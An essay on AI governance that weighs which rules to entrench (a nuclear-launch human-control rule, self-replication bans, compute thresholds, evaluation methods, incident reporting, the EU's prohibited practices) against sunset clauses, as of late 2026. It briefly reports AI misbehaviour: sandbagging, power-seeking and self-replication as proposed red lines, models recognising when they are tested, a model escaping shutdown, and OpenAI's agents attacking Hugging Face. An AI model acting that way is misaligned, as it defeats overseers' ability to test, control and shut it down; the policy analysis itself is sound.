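In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former heads of state and other prominent people asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that nobody can shut down. The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. It wants a treaty with auditable verification and an independent body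 to oversee it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, had already proposed red lines in 2024. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, an earlier statement signed by many of the same people called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (hiding abilities during tests). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines.

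The campaign thinks red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that states can agree on. This is also a weakness, because states agree most easily to give up things they never wanted.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, worry more about bad laws that last. Their example is a California rule on furniture flammability that in effect became a national standard. Years later, people understood that the flame retardants it had spread harmed people's health. Dickinson and Frazier would mostly let courts apply existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation to AI. If legislators insist on new statutes, they recommend sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until regulators can enforce it.

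Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* similarly warns that the EU AI Act may be premature, could commit institutions to the wrong course and will be difficult to amend. The Omnibus has since shown that legislators can postpone much of the Act within about eight months. But they kept its basic categories, so the Act could still commit institutions to the wrong course.

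Courts can make a company pay after its hiring tool discriminates against someone, but they can do much less about a system that has copied itself onto thousands of computers. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for truly novel systemic risks, so for those risks they and the red-line campaign mainly disagree about whether a rule should lapse unless legislators renew it.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

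The campaign proposed that states endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, then set out a clearer list at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. Under this plan, the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations by the end of the year, or a group of willing states would launch them. The campaign held six workshops in its first six months, and participants kept naming the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and help with biological weapons.

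Governments moved more slowly. They held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and the second will be in May 2027 (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*). In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). That month the Security Council discussed the risks of frontier AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed ..." (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*).

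Governments and companies came closest to an agreement in Paris on 9 November. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways to shut them down. The declaration contains no prohibitions. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", so it may not apply to a model that has escaped. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the red-lines campaign, said the declaration lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Dutch government's copy lists nine states, but dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that President Macron later counted 18 leaders.

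The talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Four days later, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had proposed the resolution, and the Russian news site CNews reports that Western governments particularly disliked its passages on sharing technology.

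The campaign was about to miss its deadline. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to start discussing a framework for AI risks. He wanted them to develop one within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), but his term ends in December.

### Four tests

Suppose a later government would relax a rule for a short-term advantage with probability a, if it easily could, and that this would do harm H. Entrenching the rule prevents a share d of that harm, which depends largely on whether others would notice a breach. But the rule may be mistaken, with probability m, and being stuck with it would then do harm C. Entrenchment is worthwhile if:

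daH > mC

A drafter can therefore ask whether the harm would be irreversible (large H), whether the rule's definition will still work as the technology changes (small m), whether others could verify a breach (higher d), and whether the parties will be strongly tempted to defect (higher a).

Suppose a ban on some catastrophic use of AI has a 20 percent chance of being relaxed opportunistically, which would do 100 units of harm, and a 10 percent chance of being mistaken, in which case keeping it would do 10 units of harm. Entrenching the ban is worthwhile even if it prevents only a tenth of the harm from relaxation, because it would still avert 2 units of expected harm and cause only 1. Now suppose a form for reporting incidents has the same 20 percent chance of being relaxed opportunistically, but relaxing it would do only 5 units of harm. The form also has a 50 percent chance of becoming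 outdated, in which case keeping it would do 4 units of harm. Entrenching the form is a bad idea even if it prevents every opportunistic change, because it would avert 1 unit of expected harm and cause 2.

A rule therefore doesn't need to pass all four tests. Someone who favours lighter regulation could fairly reply that mistaken rules also do irreversible harm, such as when patients die while a rule delays a medicine. This is a good reason to count such deaths in C. But those losses usually build up over years, so even a slow amendment procedure has some chance to limit them.

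### Six rules

| Rule | Irreversible harm? | Lasting definition? | Verifiable breach? | Temptation to defect | What to entrench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | Mostly | Hardly | Low, except in a crisis | The whole rule |
| No unauthorised self-replication | Probably | Partly | Partly | Low for copying, high for self-improvement | The ban on copying |
| Training compute threshold | Possibly | No | For large runs | High | The duty to keep a limit |
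| Evaluation methods | Indirectly | No | If testers publish them | High | Independent testing, burden of proof |
| Incident reporting | Rarely | Duty yes, categories no | Often late | Moderate | The duty to report |
| EU's prohibited practices | For some victims | Varies | Varies | High for police | Limits on governments |

**Human control of nuclear launch.** The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guterres made the same point to the Security Council in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). It is hard to think of a discovery that would make this rule a mistake, so making it hard to change carries little risk.

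The main weakness of a treaty requiring human control over nuclear launches is verification, because no nuclear power will show a rival its launch software. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might also want automatic retaliation. And if a president has three minutes to accept an AI system's recommendation, human control may be a formality. The treaty should therefore require more than human approval, for example that officers check any warning of an attack against data the AI hasn't processed. It could have no end date, no reservations and no withdrawal clause, since governments would give up very little by staying in.

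**Unauthorised self-replication.** The campaign's example covers both replication and self-improvement, in systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A ban on models copying themselves onto other people's computers is a good candidate for entrenchment, because few companies want this to happen and it may be impossible to find all the copies afterwards. A ban on self-improvement is a weaker candidate. AI companies already use models to debug code and design experiments for later models, and they have strong reasons to continue. There is also no settled definition of "significantly".

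The word "capable" is also too broad, because an ordinary coding agent that can rent a server may be capable of copying itself. A lasting rule should prohibit developers from letting a system copy itself outside approved computers, and should say who can approve them, so that an engineer can't do so with one click. Regulators could update the tests for risky capabilities separately. Outsiders would notice some breaches, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but they might never learn of a copy that stayed inside its developer's network.

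**Training compute thresholds.** The temptation to exceed a compute limit is strong and the harm may be permanent, but a fixed number becomes outdated. As algorithms improve, models trained below the limit become more capable. The number also stops singling out the few largest models. Dickinson and Frazier point out that a threshold written for extreme cases ends up covering many more models than intended. If a legislature entrenched one number both to limit capabilities and to single out the largest models, the rule could become too loose for the most dangerous models and too strict for ordinary ones.

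**Evaluation methods.** Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Geneva meeting that tests had shown frontier models can recognise when someone is testing them. A treaty that fixed the test questions in advance would probably miss such problems. The IDAIS scientists want investment in automated testing so that tests keep up with the models. Developers shouldn't choose their own tests, because they would benefit from easier ones. The lasting rules should be that independent testers choose the methods and publish them when it is safe to do so, and that an inconclusive result doesn't count as a pass.

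**Incident reporting.** A missed report can usually be remedied, and the categories will change as new kinds of incident appear. The duty to report deserves more protection than the form of the reports, because companies will want to hide embarrassing incidents and reports become more useful when regulators can compare many years of them. An ordinary statute without a sunset clause is probably enough. It should protect whistleblowers, since they may be the only people outside management who know that a company has failed to report an incident. The signatories in Paris promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but on reporting they only recognised "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements".

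**The EU's prohibited practices.** Article 5 of the AI Act bans, among other things, social scoring, some manipulative systems and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Some of these bans need more protection from change than others. The ban on emotion recognition at work depends on a category of technology that may change, and legislators may need to adjust its exceptions for medical and safety uses. The limits on police protect people from the governments that write the rules, and a government will be most tempted to relax them after a terrorist attack. Courts already have some power to stop a government from doing so under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ordinary legislation can't change. The EU's normal legislative procedure seems to make the other bans hard enough to change.

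### Fixed purposes and adjustable numbers

In most of these rules, only one part should last. The main text of a compute treaty could oblige states to keep a limit on compute, and changing that text would need the consent of every leading AI state. The level of the limit could go in an annex that the parties adjust, as they do under the Montreal Protocol, and experts could update the testing methods without a vote.

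A fixed purpose such as "safe AI" restrains nobody, because a government can claim that almost any compute limit serves it. The purpose has to limit which adjustments are allowed. For example, the rules could let the parties raise the compute limit only after an expert panel publishes a finding that the new limit wouldn't increase the risk of losing control of a model. Similarly, the European Commission can remove a use from the EU's high-risk list only if overall protection doesn't fall.

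The treaty could also let a simple majority tighten the limit but require three-quarters to loosen it. This helps against competitive pressure, but it also makes mistaken tightening hard to reverse. Suppose the right limit never changes, and at each annual review the experts are equally likely to recommend a limit that is too strict, correct or too loose. If the parties accept every recommendation to tighten and can never agree to loosen, the experts' errors alone create an 80 percent chance that the limit is too strict after four reviews.

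One remedy is to let each tighter limit lapse after a year unless a second, independent panel supports it. If the panels' errors were unrelated, the chance that too strict a limit outlasts the year would fall from one in three to one in nine. Real panels read the same studies, so the improvement would be smaller. A lapse would be much safer than a sunset on the whole treaty because it would restore the old limit instead of leaving none.

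### Where sunset clauses fit

Sunset clauses suit detailed requirements that legislators are likely to get wrong, such as the contents of an annual risk assessment. If such a requirement lapses by accident, regulators can usually restore it before much harm occurs. Sunset clauses are a poor fit for red lines, because something irreversible might happen during a few months without a rule.

Frazier distinguishes a clause that simply ends a law from one that lets legislators extend it after a trial period. The first kind works best for emergency powers. The second needs clear criteria and an evaluator with the money and data to apply them. Without these, he warns, legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review, then make the law permanent after a poor one. He suggests that university AI law centres could act as independent evaluators.

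A sunrise clause delays a law until a condition is met, which can keep the law from starting before its regulator is ready. California's privacy agency fell behind its deadlines for writing rules, and a court delayed enforcement of the rules. Frazier thinks the legislature could have avoided this by making the law start only once the agency had hired enough staff. But a governor who disliked the law could then block it by not hiring anyone. A sunrise clause for an AI law therefore needs a final date on which the main duties start even if the condition hasn't been met, as the Commission proposed for the EU's high-risk rules.

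### Intelsat's provisional start

Sometimes states need an institution before they know how to design it. In 1964 the United States and its partners set up Intelsat, an international organisation to run communications satellites, under interim agreements. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and at first held about 61 percent of the votes. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following year. The interim agreements committed the members to work out permanent ones, and stayed in force until the permanent ones were ready.

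The members completed the permanent agreements in 1971. These capped each member's share of the governing board's votes at 40 percent and phased out Comsat's role as manager. By then, other countries had gained experience with satellites. They had also had some leverage from the start, because a call from New York to Paris needed a ground station in France as well as one in America.

Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed copying this two-stage arrangement for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The main attraction is speed, because governments could start with a simple agreement that the leading country would accept and settle the harder questions once they knew more about the technology. Keeping the first agreement in force until the second replaced it would avoid the gap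 that followed New START.

The comparison is weakest on bargaining power. Intelsat's leading member needed its partners more as the network grew, but a country that controlled AGI might need them less. Its partners would have most leverage at the beginning, when the project still depended on their chip-making equipment, money or scientists, so they shouldn't leave the permanent terms entirely to later negotiations. The interim agreement could reduce the leading country's share of the votes automatically after five years unless everyone agreed otherwise. That country could still refuse to honour the change, but it would be breaking a clear promise.

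### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

Legislators can also entrench the absence of rules. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Supporters of a ten-year ban on a broad class of state AI laws wanted to spare companies 50 different sets of rules, and Colorado's experience shows that a state can pass an AI law before it is ready. Dickinson and Frazier also consider a patchwork of lasting state laws one of the worst outcomes, but they want any federal AI law to be narrow, based on evidence and temporary. A ten-year ban is not temporary in practice, because AI may change more in that time than most legislators can imagine.

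The ban would also have been easier to create than to repeal. As part of a budget bill, it could have passed the Senate with a simple majority, but repealing it through an ordinary bill would usually have required 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. If a new danger had appeared in 2029, 41 senators could have blocked a repeal that would have let states respond. People who want sunsets for AI laws because nobody understands the technology yet should want them for bans on such laws too. A two-year ban, with exceptions for severe harms and a review of what states were prevented from doing, would fit their argument much better.

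### Who has the right to bind later governments

Legislators in 2046 will know far more about AI than today's legislators, and many of the people they represent will have had no say in rules written now. One could argue that nobody today therefore has the standing to entrench any rule. This argument is strong against entrenching an evaluation method or a compute threshold, which would restrict later governments and give them little in return.

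The objection that entrenchment binds later governments is weaker against rules that prevent irreversible harm. If a government allows a system that escapes human control, its successors can't reverse that decision, whereas if it bans the system, they can still lift the ban. Failing to entrench a rule can therefore bind later governments more tightly than entrenching it. But bans can also have lasting effects, since a country that gives up a technological lead might never regain it.

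Who entrenches a rule also matters. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres warned that power was moving from governments to a few companies and individuals. A red line that two governments built permanently into everyone's chips would be hard to defend to other countries, even if it was a good rule. A treaty ratified by many parliaments would have a better claim to last, particularly if it left a lawful way to change the rule.

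A required delay can make a rule harder to change without giving a minority a permanent veto. In Sweden, for example, parliament normally changes the constitution by approving the same text twice, with an election in between. An AI treaty could require its parties to approve any loosening of a red line twice, a year apart, with a new expert report before the second vote. A government that wanted to exploit a temporary lead would have to wait, and voters or new evidence might stop it in the meantime. A majority that still thought the rule was wrong after a year could change it.
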